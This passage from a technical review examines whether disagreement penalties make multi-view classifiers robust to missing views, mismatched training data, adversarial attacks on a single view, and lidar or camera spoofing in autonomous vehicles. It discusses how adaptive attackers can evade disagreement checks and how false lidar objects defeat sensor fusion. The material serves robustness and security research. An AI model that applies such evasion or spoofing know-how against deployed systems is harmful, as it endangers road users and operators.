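The closest measured result comes from a related penalty, which compares a system's output on a damaged input with its output on the intact version. Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, trained a network to rate the sentiment of video clips from −3 to 3. They deleted stretches of text, sound or video and penalised the network when its output moved away from its output for the complete clip. Over a range of deletions, the mean error was 0.5970 with the penalty and 0.6023 without it. The difference of 0.0053 is about as large as the standard deviations over five training runs (0.0046 and 0.0059), and Kong and colleagues do not claim that it is significant. Training only on complete clips raised the error by 0.0095, so training on damaged clips seems to have helped more than the penalty did.

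Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, used a similar consistency term for medical predictions from X-rays, heart recordings, laboratory values and text. They attribute their gains to training with missing modalities and, on one of two datasets, to a learned reliability weight for each modality. They do not name the consistency term as a source of improvement.

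Both penalties work in one direction only. The training step adjusts the output for the damaged input and holds the output for the intact input fixed, so the damaged input cannot make it worse. This requires knowing which input is damaged, as designers do when they damaged it themselves. With a penalty between a camera classifier and a text classifier, neither input is known to be intact, so neither output can serve as the reference.

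*Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) reports more favourable results, but it tests yet another method, a geometric regulariser that promotes both agreement and diversity. When one modality was missing or noisy, the regularised system tended to be more accurate than the baseline, and its accuracy declined more smoothly as noise increased, notably for radar and WiFi signals. The gain could come from either the agreement or the diversity.

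### Mismatched views in the training data

Damaged training data is a separate problem, because the penalty then pushes the classifiers to agree on pairs of views where they should disagree. The amount of harm depends on how disagreement is measured. Suppose classifier B always assigns probability 1 to the correct class for its own view, and a fraction *m* of the training pairs are mismatched. When classifier A receives a view of a bedroom, B outputs "bedroom" in a fraction 1 − *m* of cases and some other class in the rest.

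- Squared difference between probabilities: A minimises the penalty by outputting the average of B's answers. With *m* at 30%, its probability for "bedroom" falls to 0.7.
- Plain distance: A minimises the penalty by putting all its probability on B's most frequent answer, so a minority of mismatches changes nothing.
- Conflictive degree: if A is certain of "bedroom", it incurs an average penalty of *m*. If it outputs no evidence, it incurs none, so even a few mismatches favour withholding evidence.

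At most, random mismatches therefore lower the classifier's confidence. Systematic mismatches can do more harm. If more than half of the bedrooms came with a description of a bathroom, the first two measures would both push A towards "bathroom". Labels counteract this only if they are correct for each view. When a view has been swapped but keeps the label of the whole instance, the ordinary classification loss trains that view's classifier to predict the wrong class, so mismatched training data harm systems without a penalty as well.

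One remedy, used by Christoudias and colleagues, is to find the mismatched pairs before learning from them. Their method uses conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one view remains once the other is known. It relies on uninformative content, such as silence or a motionless head, occurring with every class, whereas a nod occurs mostly with "yes". An invented set of 16 recordings illustrates the calculation.

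| | Nod | Shake | Still |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| "No" | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Silence | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Among the five recordings with a nod, four contain "yes" and one contains silence, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Speech is more varied among the six with a still head, and the entropy is 1.25 bits. The threshold is the average over all 16 recordings, 0.92 bits. A nod or a shake falls below it and counts as informative, while a still head is above it and counts as background. When the same calculation is applied to speech, "yes" and "no" are informative and silence is background. The method removes a pair if exactly one of its views is informative, so it removes "yes" with a still head but keeps silence with a still head. In this example it removes four of the 16 recordings. Real recordings are continuous, so Christoudias and colleagues estimate the probabilities from smoothed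 densities instead of counts.

They tested the filter on 15 people who answered an on-screen character's yes-or-no questions by speaking and moving their heads. To create disagreement, they replaced some head movements with noise or with real movements from other parts of the conversation, and some of the speech with babble. In one experiment, labels from the speech trained a classifier for head gestures. Up to about 20% disagreement, training worked equally well with and without the filter. At higher levels, ordinary training failed, but filtered training still produced an accurate classifier at up to 50%. Beyond that, the filtered results became worse and much more variable. In another experiment, both classifiers started from 15 labelled examples and then labelled further examples for each other. At 70% disagreement, ordinary co-training was no better than using the 15 labels alone, but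 the filtered version performed well at every level they tried.

The filter can find occluded or silent views, but its main limitation is that it cannot detect a pair whose views show different real classes, such as a bedroom paired with a bathroom. If "yes" came with a shake of the head, both views would count as informative and the pair would pass. Christoudias and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a real class may occur with itself or with background, but never with another real class. They also expect methods that minimise the squared difference between classifiers to fail when many views disagree. They suggest the filter as a remedy, but their experiments cover only co-training.

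Duan and colleagues address the bedroom-and-bathroom case. They identify suspect views by their losses over repeated cycles of training, then retrain from scratch with less weight on those views. They tested this on eight datasets, altering all but two views in up to 60% of the instances in both the training and test sets, and adding noise to some test instances. The digits dataset has six views, so each altered instance had four wrong views. With 60% of instances altered, accuracy on the digits fell from 99.12% to 92.32%. It fell from 99.20% to 89.12% with their 2025 method, which does not correct for conflict in training, and from 98.72% to 78.57% with Xu's method.

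Most of the lead over Xu's method comes from neither conflict-aware fusion nor the correction in training. Four datasets had an ablation with 40% of instances affected:

- Replacing the fusion rule with simple averaging cost at most 0.31 points, if one takes the best version with averaging on each dataset.
- Leaving out both the initial training to the point of overfitting and the cycles in the learning rate cost between 0.33 and 1.75 points. Standard deviations ranged from about 0.4 to 2.1 points.
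- Merging the views' features and using a single network cost between 4.9 and 10.3 points.

On the digits, the full method led Xu's by 10.6 points at this level of conflict, and Duan's 2025 method already led Xu's by 8.6. The lead most likely comes from two features that both Duan methods have and Xu's lacks: fuzzy memberships in place of evidence, and a matching loss function.

The correction in training improved the identification of conflicts more than it improved accuracy. Duan and colleagues measured the share of conflicting instances accepted as clean when the uncertainty threshold accepts 95% of the clean instances. On the digits, this share was 22% for the new method, 52% for the 2025 version and more than 85% for two recent evidential methods. The correction slightly reduces accuracy when there is little to correct. On a set of web images without conflict, accuracy was 46.89%, compared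 with 48.23% for the 2025 version. Duan and colleagues suspect that the method sometimes divides clean and conflicting views incorrectly.

The same benchmark indirectly compares training with and without a disagreement penalty, because it includes Xu's method, which has one, and an extended version of Han's, which does not. Without conflict, Xu's method was more accurate on six of the eight datasets. With 20%, 40% or 60% of the instances in conflict, it was less accurate on five of the eight. On a set of fashion images, for instance, its accuracy was 97.93% against 96.21% without conflict, but 81.10% against 83.04% with 60% of the instances in conflict (standard deviations 0.60 and 0.69). On aerial images of land use, however, it was more than 13 percentage points ahead with or without conflict.

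One would expect this reversal if the penalty pulls sound classifiers towards misleading ones. It is weak evidence for that explanation, because the two methods also use different fusion rules, and both the training and test data contained conflict. The conflict-free figures for Xu's method on Scene15 and PIE are also identical to those in the original paper, so they may not come from the same set of runs as the rest.

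### From benchmarks to real faults

Many of these datasets are too small for detecting a modest effect. If a fifth of the instances are used for testing, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues and Duan and colleagues, PIE has 136 test instances. At an accuracy of 84%, the choice of test faces alone gives a standard error of about 3 points, which retraining on the same split does not reduce. Xu and colleagues used only the first ten of CUB's 200 bird species, or about 600 pictures, so the uncertainty there is at least as large, and their 2.1-point lead over Liu's method on the conflicting set could easily be due to chance. They also describe Caltech101 inconsistently, with ten categories in the text and 101 in the table of datasets.

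Most benchmarks also supply precomputed features, and the experimenters corrupt these instead of the original images or audio. The same amount of noise may be negligible or overwhelming, depending on the features' scale. Corrupting features can also make a system look more robust than it is. In the sentiment experiment, Kong and colleagues at first deleted stretches of text after a language model had encoded the whole sentence, so the remaining features still carried traces of the missing words. When they deleted the words before encoding, the macro-F1 score, an average of per-class accuracy measures, fell from 0.639 to 0.607.

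Swapping views at random to create conflicts spreads the errors evenly, whereas a real depth camera is more likely to confuse similar rooms, and a real fault tends to persist from one moment to the next. *Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification* compared several methods on the digits with different combinations of conflicting views, and accuracy depended on which views conflicted. An average over random swaps can therefore hide a serious dependence on one sensor.

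Comparisons with only a few closely related methods may also make a method look better than it is. *Fusion or Confusion* (2025) tested three specialised methods for missing modalities on medical data against a simple baseline, and none reliably did better at any rate of missing data. The evidential papers need a similarly simple baseline, such as averaging the probabilities from one ordinary classifier per view.

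Xu and colleagues do not give the penalty weight they used or explain how they chose it. A weight chosen on clean validation data may suit clean inputs but harm robustness, and choosing it on the damaged test set will overstate the benefit. Kong and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own work, because they had looked at their test data during development. A sounder procedure would set aside separate validation data with its own damage, try several weights with the fusion rule fixed, and use the test set once. Including a weight of zero would also provide the missing ablation.

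## Experiments with adversarial attacks on one view

Random noise rarely hits a classifier's weakest point, whereas an attacker searches for it. Yang, Lin and colleagues, in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define the worst single-view attack on view i as:

- δ = the change, no larger than ε, that maximises L(f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y)

Here f is the whole system, xᵢ the attacked view, x₋ᵢ the untouched views, y the true class and L the loss. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so experimenters approximate it with projected gradient descent. At each step, the attacker calculates how the loss responds to each feature of the attacked view, moves every feature a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value. This is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker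 knows the model's parameters.

A simple classifier shows why an attack does more damage than noise. Suppose a view has 484 features, as one view of the PIE face images does, and each feature has a weight of 0.5 or −0.5 in the score for a class. If the attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 8/255, they can shift the score by 484 × 0.5 × 8/255, or about 7.6. Changing every feature by the same amount in random directions typically shifts the score by only 0.35, because most of the changes cancel out. Good results with noise therefore don't reliably predict good results under attack.

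A disagreement penalty on clean data does not address this weakness. It brings the classifiers' outputs together at the training inputs but does not limit how fast those outputs change nearby, so two classifiers can agree on every clean instance and still be very sensitive to small changes in their inputs.

### Attacks on evidential systems

Wang and colleagues attacked one randomly chosen view of each test instance, using ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, and averaged the accuracy over five runs. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the attack. Of the three methods, only Xu and colleagues' has a disagreement penalty. The extended version of Han and colleagues' method adds a view that joins the features of all the others.

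| Dataset | Views | Xu and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE (faces) | 3 | 93.68 → 41.62 | 91.85 → 17.79 | 93.75 → 40.29 |
| Scene (places) | 3 | 73.20 → 6.67 | 67.71 → 18.19 | 71.61 → 13.51 |
| Leaves (plant species) | 3 | 94.63 → 54.40 | 86.81 → 21.00 | 98.44 → 73.44 |
| NUS-WIDE (web images) | 5 | 41.21 → 16.83 | 35.67 → 15.42 | 35.58 → 16.71 |
| MSRC (objects) | 5 | 92.38 → 80.00 | 92.38 → 72.38 | 90.48 → 83.81 |
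| Fashion (clothing) | 3 | 95.24 → 18.28 | 95.40 → 31.28 | 96.21 → 74.94 |

On Scene, Xu and colleagues' penalised method did no better than guessing among the 15 classes, although two of the three views were intact. Under attack, it beat Han and colleagues' method on four datasets and the extended version on two, but its leads over the extended version were only 1.3 and 0.1 points, with standard deviations between 8 and 19. On Fashion it trailed the extended version by 57 points, far more than the variation between runs, which was at most 3 points for either method. Average accuracy under attack across the six datasets was 36.3% for Xu and colleagues' method, 29.3% for Han and colleagues' and 50.5% for the extended version.

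These systems differ in their fusion rules, losses and number of inputs, so the table does not isolate the penalty's effect. It does show that training with a penalty on clean data gives no reliable protection. The attacked figures are a better basis for comparison than the size of each fall, because Wang and colleagues probably copied the clean figures for Han and colleagues' method on PIE and Scene, which are identical to those Xu and colleagues had published.

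The fusion rules help explain how one attacked view can outweigh two clean ones. Suppose a three-class system has two clean views, each with evidence (12, 0, 0). If the system adds or averages evidence, the attacked view must give a wrong class more than 24 units to change the answer. Under Dempster's rule it must give more than 72, because the product term increases the combined evidence when the clean views agree. An attack can in principle exceed either threshold, since evidence has no upper limit.

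The same attack can also lower the reported uncertainty, as it did for Xu and colleagues' model on PIE. The main part of the evidential loss rises with the evidence for wrong classes. In a three-class problem with no evidence for any class, adding 12 units of evidence for a wrong class raises this part of the loss from 1.5 to 3.25 and lowers the uncertainty mass from 1 to 0.2. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore has a reason to add such evidence, even without aiming to lower the uncertainty.

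This contrasts with early optimism about evidential classifiers. Sensoy and colleagues reported in 2018 that theirs withstood adversarial perturbations better than earlier methods. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, instead describe such classifiers as particularly vulnerable and prone to overconfident errors. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that strengthening the loss's penalty on wrong evidence made a classifier more uncertain about images altered by a one-step attack.

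### Training on attacked inputs

The standard defence is adversarial training, which mixes attacked inputs into the training data. This exposes the classifiers to changes that clean training misses, and any disagreement penalty in the loss then applies to the attacked inputs too. Wang and colleagues retrained some of the earlier methods this way. The table compares the retrained methods' accuracy under attack with that of Wang and colleagues' own defence, which also trains on attacked inputs.

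| Dataset | Xu and colleagues, retrained | Extended version of Han and colleagues, retrained | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 7.50 | 1.47 | 88.97 |
| Scene | 33.00 | 42.74 | 48.67 |
| Leaves | 78.81 | 79.44 | 87.25 |
| NUS-WIDE | 25.38 | 27.04 | 29.83 |
| MSRC | 60.48 | 80.95 | 89.05 |
| Fashion | 90.70 | 20.36 | 91.19 |

Adversarial training raised the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' method from 18% to 91% on Fashion but lowered it from 42% to 7.5% on PIE. It lowered the accuracy of the extended version of Han and colleagues' method from 75% to 20% on Fashion, and left it at the level of random guessing among PIE's 68 faces. These results suggest that training failed in some cases, so they are weak evidence about the penalty. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* reports that adversarial training of evidential classifiers is sensitive to the strength of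 the term that penalises wrong evidence and can become ineffective, which may explain the failures.

Wang and colleagues' defence has two stages. In the first, they pretrain one evidential classifier per view on clean and attacked instances, then freeze a copy of each. In the second, they use the frozen classifiers' evidence to give every feature a score between 0 and 1, and these scores split each view into a part presumed clean and a part presumed attacked. A small network repairs the part presumed attacked, an attention step reduces the influence of features that still look unreliable, and Dempster's rule combines the views. The losses of both stages include the disagreement penalty.

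Their ablation is the closest available test of such a penalty's effect under attack. It covers three datasets, with one view attacked. The table gives accuracy ± standard deviation over five runs.

| Version | PIE | Scene | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 88.97 ± 4.08 | 48.67 ± 3.97 | 87.25 ± 5.90 |
| Without the disagreement penalty | 86.47 ± 3.80 | 47.54 ± 4.55 | 86.81 ± 4.92 |
| Without the repair step | 82.79 ± 2.35 | 41.58 ± 6.91 | 84.25 ± 6.92 |
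| Without pretraining and attention | 51.62 ± 14.46 | 48.34 ± 5.14 | 67.56 ± 5.03 |
| Without splitting the features | 5.44 ± 3.50 | 46.13 ± 5.85 | 11.31 ± 6.30 |

Removing the penalty lowers performance by 2.5 points on PIE, 1.1 on Scene and 0.4 on Leaves, but each difference is smaller than one standard deviation. The standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is a fairer comparison, and it is about 2.5 points for PIE, 2.7 for Scene and 3.4 for Leaves. The results are therefore compatible with a small benefit, no effect or slight harm. With this much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true 2.5-point effect on PIE would take about 40 runs of each version. Wang and colleagues also put little emphasis on the penalty and describe the other two losses as more useful.

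The paper also does not state whether the version without the penalty omits it from pretraining. If only the second stage omits it, the penalty had already shaped the pretrained classifiers, and the ablation may understate its effect. The row without pretraining does not resolve this, because skipping pretraining removes the penalty's first use along with 1,000 rounds of training on attacked data and the attention step.

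A small effect would be unsurprising. Every training instance has a label, so the classification loss already moves an attacked view's prediction towards the correct class, and the penalty adds little.

Wang and colleagues' uncertainty results also help to show whether the system could warn its users. On MSRC, when they attacked only a few of the five views, the distribution of uncertainty stayed close to that on clean data, and uncertainty rose gradually as they attacked more. They take this as a sign of reliability. However, attacking one view lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 89.1%, so the defence misclassified about one more sample in ten without a matching rise in uncertainty. A separate disagreement score might have revealed those errors, but they did not report one.

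### Looking for the odd one out

Yang and colleagues, who published their work in 2021, preserve the disagreement and train the system to find its source. They start with networks that extract features from three modalities, pretrain them on clean data, and freeze them. Later training therefore cannot bring an attacked modality's features back into line with the rest. They then add an odd-one-out network, *o*, which receives all three sets of features and outputs four probabilities: one for each modality being the inconsistent one, and a fourth for all three being consistent. Its loss is:

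- Loss = −log o₄(all clean) − Σᵢ log oᵢ(modality i attacked)

The sum runs over the three modalities, so one clean instance supplies four training cases. A network that gives every option a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 5.5, and one that gives the right option a probability of 0.9 each time has a loss of about 0.42.

The four probabilities from this network control the fusion. Four other small networks combine the features. Three each leave out a different modality, and the fourth uses every modality. The system averages their outputs, weighted by the probabilities. If *o* gives a 90% probability that the audio is inconsistent, the network that leaves out audio gets 90% of the weight, and the audio can influence the answer only through the remaining 10%.

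In each training step, Yang and colleagues attack the modalities one at a time, computing each attack against the current version of the full system. They then train the odd-one-out and fusion networks to identify the attacked modality and still give the right answer. At test time the attacker also knows the full system, including the odd-one-out network.

They tested the method on video clips of kitchen activities, driving scenes and film reviews. The next table gives the percentages of actions identified correctly in the kitchen clips, where the system has to name both the verb and the noun of an action, such as "cut onion".

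| System | No attack | Images attacked | Motion attacked | Audio attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features, clean training | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Averaged class scores, clean training | 27.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Earlier ensembling method, trained on attacks | 30.5 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Earlier gating method, trained on attacks | 30.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| Random odd-one-out output | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
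| Odd-one-out network, comparing class scores | 31.2 | 13.1 | 16.7 | 13.8 |
| Odd-one-out network, comparing features | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Only the two clean modalities | – | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |

Averaging class scores is a soft vote among three classifiers, and an attack on any one of them brought accuracy to zero. The odd-one-out method came within 1.7 to 5.1 points of a system that is given the modality to ignore in advance. The method gave no protection when its odd-one-out output was random, so the extra fusion networks alone do not explain the result.

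Compared with the better of the two earlier robust methods, the gains were 7.8 to 25.2 points on recognising verbs, nouns and complete actions, and 19.7 to 48.2 points of average precision on detecting cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The abstract gives gains of 1.6 to 6.7 points for sentiment in film reviews, although the smallest gain in the results is 2.55. On clean data, the method scored up to 3 points of average precision lower than joined features on the driving scenes, and no lower on the other two tasks.

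Detection of the attacked modality was less convincing on its own. The network recognised only 66.8% of clean kitchen clips as clean and raised a false alarm on the rest. If one clip in a thousand were under attack, a user would see more than 300 false alarms for each real one. This is tolerable when the network is used to weight the modalities, because a false alarm then only discards some useful information, but the network would be useless as an alarm that stops the system. On the driving scenes, it recognised 96.2% of clean inputs and identified the attacked modality at least 93.5% of the time.

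Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. The camera image and two depth maps that make up the driving data share a lot of information, whereas the images, motion and sound in the kitchen data share less. If a clip's sound doesn't predict its images well, it is hard to recognise when an image is abnormal.

The comparison of features with class scores matters for any system that measures disagreement between predictions. When the odd-one-out network received only the class scores from the single-modality classifiers, it identified attacked audio in the kitchen clips 52.8% of the time, compared with 84.7% when it received features. The drop was smaller on the driving scenes, for example from 98.0% to 90.4% for one of the depth maps. Predictions evidently keep only some of the information that reveals an attack. Still, the version that compared predictions beat both earlier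 methods on the kitchen clips.

None of Yang and colleagues' systems has a disagreement penalty, so their results do not show that a penalty would have impaired detection. Testing this would require training the feature extractors with and without a penalty, freezing them, and comparing the detection rates. The method also assumes at least three modalities, with only one under attack.

### Dissonance and transformed copies

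Another approach is to look for contradiction within the evidence. In *Evidential dissonance measure in robust multi-view classification to resist adversarial attack*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose dissonance as a measure of this contradiction. According to Wang and colleagues, Yue and colleagues attribute the weakness of evidential multi-view systems to the difficulty of judging the quality of attacked inputs.

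In subjective logic, the theory that opinions come from, dissonance is high when an opinion contains strong and evenly matched beliefs in different classes. If only two classes have belief, dissonance equals twice the smaller belief. Averaging evidence of (12, 0, 0) with (0, 12, 0) gives two beliefs of 0.4, so the dissonance is 0.8. If both views give (12, 0, 0), the dissonance is zero. The uncertainty mass is 0.2 in both cases.

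An overconfident attack can be harder to detect from the fused opinion but easier to detect by comparing the views before fusion. If an attacker raises the evidence for the wrong class in the second view from 12 to 120, the fused evidence becomes (6, 60, 0) and its dissonance falls from 0.8 to 0.17, because the wrong class now dominates. Xu and colleagues' conflictive degree, which compares the two views before fusion, rises from 0.51 to 0.72.

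Barker and colleagues apply the idea to systems with a single input. They make several transformed copies of the input that keep its correct class, and raise the uncertainty when the classifier's internal responses to the copies disagree. This needs no retraining, so it leaves existing disagreement intact. It reduced the acceptance rate of adversarial inputs by up to about 90%. However, the copies provide weaker evidence than separate sensors, because an attacker who changes the original input changes every copy, whereas an attack on one sensor's view leaves the other views unchanged.

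### Training classifiers to differ

Some researchers have proposed the reverse of a disagreement penalty for ensembles, which combine several classifiers of the same input. They add a loss term that rewards differences between the classifiers, because an attack designed for one often fools others that learned the same task. If the classifiers share weaknesses, a vote among them offers little protection.

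Suppose an attack fools one of three classifiers, and each of the other two independently has a 70% chance of being pushed to the same wrong class. A majority vote then fails 91% of the time. If training for diversity reduces that chance to 20%, the vote fails 36% of the time. These figures apply to an attack aimed at one classifier. An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can search for a change that fools two classifiers at once, and training for diversity may only make that search harder.

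Classifiers can be diverse and still agree on the answer. One type of diversity term rewards classifiers whose errors grow in different input directions, so that a change to the input that harms one does not harm the others. Another rewards classifiers that assign different probabilities to the wrong classes while all favouring the right one. Two classifiers with probabilities of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2) agree on the class, but the plain distance between them is 0.2. A disagreement penalty would discourage the difference that this second term rewards.

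Ensemble diversity and the disagreement penalty address different attacks. In an ensemble, every member receives the altered input, so shared weaknesses are the main danger. In a single-view attack, the other classifiers receive clean inputs, so the attack cannot change their predictions. They need to be accurate, and the fusion rule needs to give them enough influence. Evidence that diversity helps an ensemble therefore does not count against a disagreement penalty between separate sensors, nor does Wang and colleagues' small ablation count against diversity in ensembles.

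The distinction is less clear when the views are sets of features computed from one image, as in at least five of Wang and colleagues' six datasets. Tampering with the image itself would usually change every set. A system that uses such views therefore faces the ensemble problem, and classifiers trained with a penalty to respond alike may fail together.

### Attackers who know about the check

A disagreement check can look effective simply because the attacker didn't take it into account. In a weaker test, Yang and colleagues designed the attack on a single-modality classifier and then fed the altered input to the full system. With the images attacked, the gating method identified 22.7% of actions and the odd-one-out method 24.5%, so the two seemed almost equally robust. When the attack was designed using the full system, these figures fell to 6.2% for gating and 16.8% for odd-one-out. The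 systems trained only on clean data failed under both attacks.

An adaptive attacker can include the disagreement check in the attack's objective, for instance by maximising the classification loss minus a multiple of the disagreement. For example, a three-class system might average evidence from two views, with the clean view giving (12, 0, 0). An attacker who ignores the check could change the answer by making the other view give (0, 13, 0), which produces a conflictive degree of 0.525. Evidence of (100, 113, 0) also changes the answer, but the degree is only 0.364 because nearly half of the attacked view's evidence now supports the clean view's class. An alarm threshold of 0.4 would therefore catch only the first attack.

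However the attacked view divides its evidence, any attack that changes the answer on this instance keeps the conflictive degree above 0.32, so a threshold of 0.3 would catch every successful attack. This depends on the clean view's confidence. If its evidence were (2, 0, 0), the attacker would need only slightly more than 2 units of evidence for a wrong class, and the conflictive degree would be about 0.07. In almost any practical setting, a threshold low enough to catch that attack would cause constant false alarms.

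If a training penalty allows a lower threshold for flagging conflict between the classifiers, an adaptive attacker has to keep the conflict lower to avoid detection. But if the penalty works by reducing the classifiers' evidence, attacks can also succeed with less conflict, and the advantage may disappear. To test this, an experiment would have to set separate thresholds for the systems with and without the penalty, at the same false-alarm rate, and then attack each system using an objective that includes its own conflict check.

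Even an attack that takes the whole defence into account can fail for technical reasons. When Wang and colleagues roughly tripled the limit on PIE, from 8/255 to 0.1, the accuracy of their defence rose from 88.97% to 94.26%. They interpret this as a sign of its strength, but the higher limit allows every change that the lower one does, so a perfect attacker could not do worse against the same model. Either they trained a separate model for each limit or the attack missed changes that would have worked.

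The design of the defence makes it plausible that the experiments missed a successful attack. The scores that separate clean from suspect features come from a function that pushes them close to 0 or 1, where they hardly respond to small changes in the input. Projected gradient descent relies on such responses, so it has little information to use in making the defence keep the wrong features. The function also contains random numbers. If these remain active when the system makes predictions, the attack should average the gradient over many draws. Running the attack with more steps and several random starting points would be another check, as would replacing the function with a smoother version during the attack.

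Finally, an attacker may want to make the views disagree. A small change to one view could do this without changing the fused answer. If the system stops or calls a person whenever its views disagree, the attacker could then trigger that response at will. Tests that count only wrong classifications miss this attack, and a lower disagreement threshold makes it easier.

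## Spoofing of cameras and lidar in vehicles

The attacks described so far alter data inside a computer. An attacker on the road has to deceive, or spoof, the sensor itself, for example by sending false laser returns to a lidar or projecting a pattern that a camera picks up. A vehicle's sensors measure different physical quantities, so spoofing one should make its readings conflict with those of the others.

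A camera measures direction precisely, but a single image is not enough to determine an object's distance. A lidar measures both, but only at scattered points. To compare the two sensors, a system uses their known positions and angles to project the lidar's points onto the camera image, then checks whether both show an object in the same place. If the lidar detects a car ten metres ahead and the camera has a clear image of empty road there, one of the sensors is wrong.

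The modality-specific classifiers in a vehicle are usually object detectors, which output a list of objects. The most basic conflict between two detectors is an object that only one of them lists. Xu and colleagues' conflictive degree would not register this conflict if a detector that finds no object outputs no evidence. To register it, the system has to treat "nothing there" as a class and count a clear view of empty road as evidence for that class.

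The vehicle studies below test agreement between sensors as a signal. None of them compares training with and without a disagreement penalty.

### False objects in the lidar data

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated lidar spoofing on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They first tested naive attacks, which add a false object regardless of what the camera sees. These generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four camera-lidar systems. The fourth, EPNET, was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

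None of the four systems has a separate disagreement check. Two use the camera's detections to decide which lidar points to examine, so a false lidar object where the camera detects nothing never reaches the second stage. The other two merge features from both sensors. Their resistance to spoofing therefore comes from how they combine the data.

The results were much worse when the false object lay in the same direction as a real car. The image then contains a car in the right place, and a flat projection does not show the mismatch in distance. Hallyburton and colleagues ran about 75 million simulated attacks of this kind on seven systems, three of which use only lidar. For nearly every real car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one attack on each system produced a false object. At 35 metres, attacks could also make about half of the real cars disappear from the output of every system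 except EPNET.

The figure of nearly 100% counts a car as attackable if any of the many settings tried succeeds, so it is not comparable with the earlier 5%. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once for 99.4% of cars. Real attempts on the same car are not independent, but the example shows how much the two measures can differ. The result shows that the weakness is widespread, but it does not show that a single attempt nearly always works.

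Existing defences did little to stop the attacks. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt two that look for physical anomalies in lidar data, such as laser beams that pass through a supposedly solid object. On the fusion systems, one missed more than 99% of the successful attacks. The other missed 58–91% and also rejected 64–97% of real objects. They did not run a third defence, LIFE, which compares camera and lidar data directly, but argued that it would fail because it compares positions in the image. They noted that LIFE's developers had listed false objects near or behind real ones as a weakness.

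The physical evidence was more limited, because Hallyburton and colleagues deceived a real lidar while both it and the spoofing device were stationary. In a simulation with Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, a false object caused an unnecessary emergency stop.

Attackers have become more capable since Hallyburton and colleagues assumed that they could add at most 200 points to a lidar scan. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated lidar attacks, cites a system that can add up to 4,200. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes an attack that hides real obstacles. In tests with moving vehicles, this attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. The camera can still detect the hidden obstacle, but the system must then accept or reject a detection that the lidar does not confirm.

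### Harmless conflicts between sensors

Such unconfirmed detections are common in ordinary driving. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. The table gives the percentage of objects that each detector found. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of detected objects that only one detector found.

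| Distance | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | One sensor only, among detected objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 25% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 42% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 53% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 54% |
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 45% |

A system that accepted only objects detected by both sensors would find 37.8% of the objects, compared with 68.8% for one that accepted objects detected by either. An alarm triggered whenever only one sensor detected an object would go off for almost half of the real objects detected, even without an attack. Some of these disagreements may be errors of position, because a detection counts only if its outline on the ground overlaps sufficiently with the true one. A camera detector that recognises a car but places it at the wrong distance can therefore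 count as having missed it.

The type of object matters as well as the distance. Traffic cones return few laser points, and 16.8% of them were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Better detectors do not remove every kind of conflict. When Cao and colleagues replaced a weak camera detector with a strong one, the share of pedestrians detected only by the camera rose from 6.4% to 13.7%. The study covers missed objects but not false detections, and it does not separate the results by weather.

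Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, catalogue many other causes of sensor disagreement that do not involve an attack. Fog shortens a lidar's range, low sun dazzles a camera, and reflective surroundings can produce ghost objects in radar data. Dirt, ageing parts and software errors also distort measurements. Sensors mounted in different places can disagree even when they work correctly, for example when a parked van hides a pedestrian from one of them. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can hide the effects of a fault, but it does not identify the faulty sensor.

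Like fog, rain can affect several sensors at once. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), simulated rain on both the camera lens and the lidar led to about 39 safety violations per run in Apollo.

Heat and vibration can also shift a sensor's angle. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a drift of 0.5 degrees as realistic, and a fusion model that did not correct for it kept 96.7% of its normal performance. But at 50 metres, 0.5 degrees moves an object sideways by 44 centimetres, about the width of a pedestrian. A strict consistency check could therefore flag an error that hardly affects the system's output.

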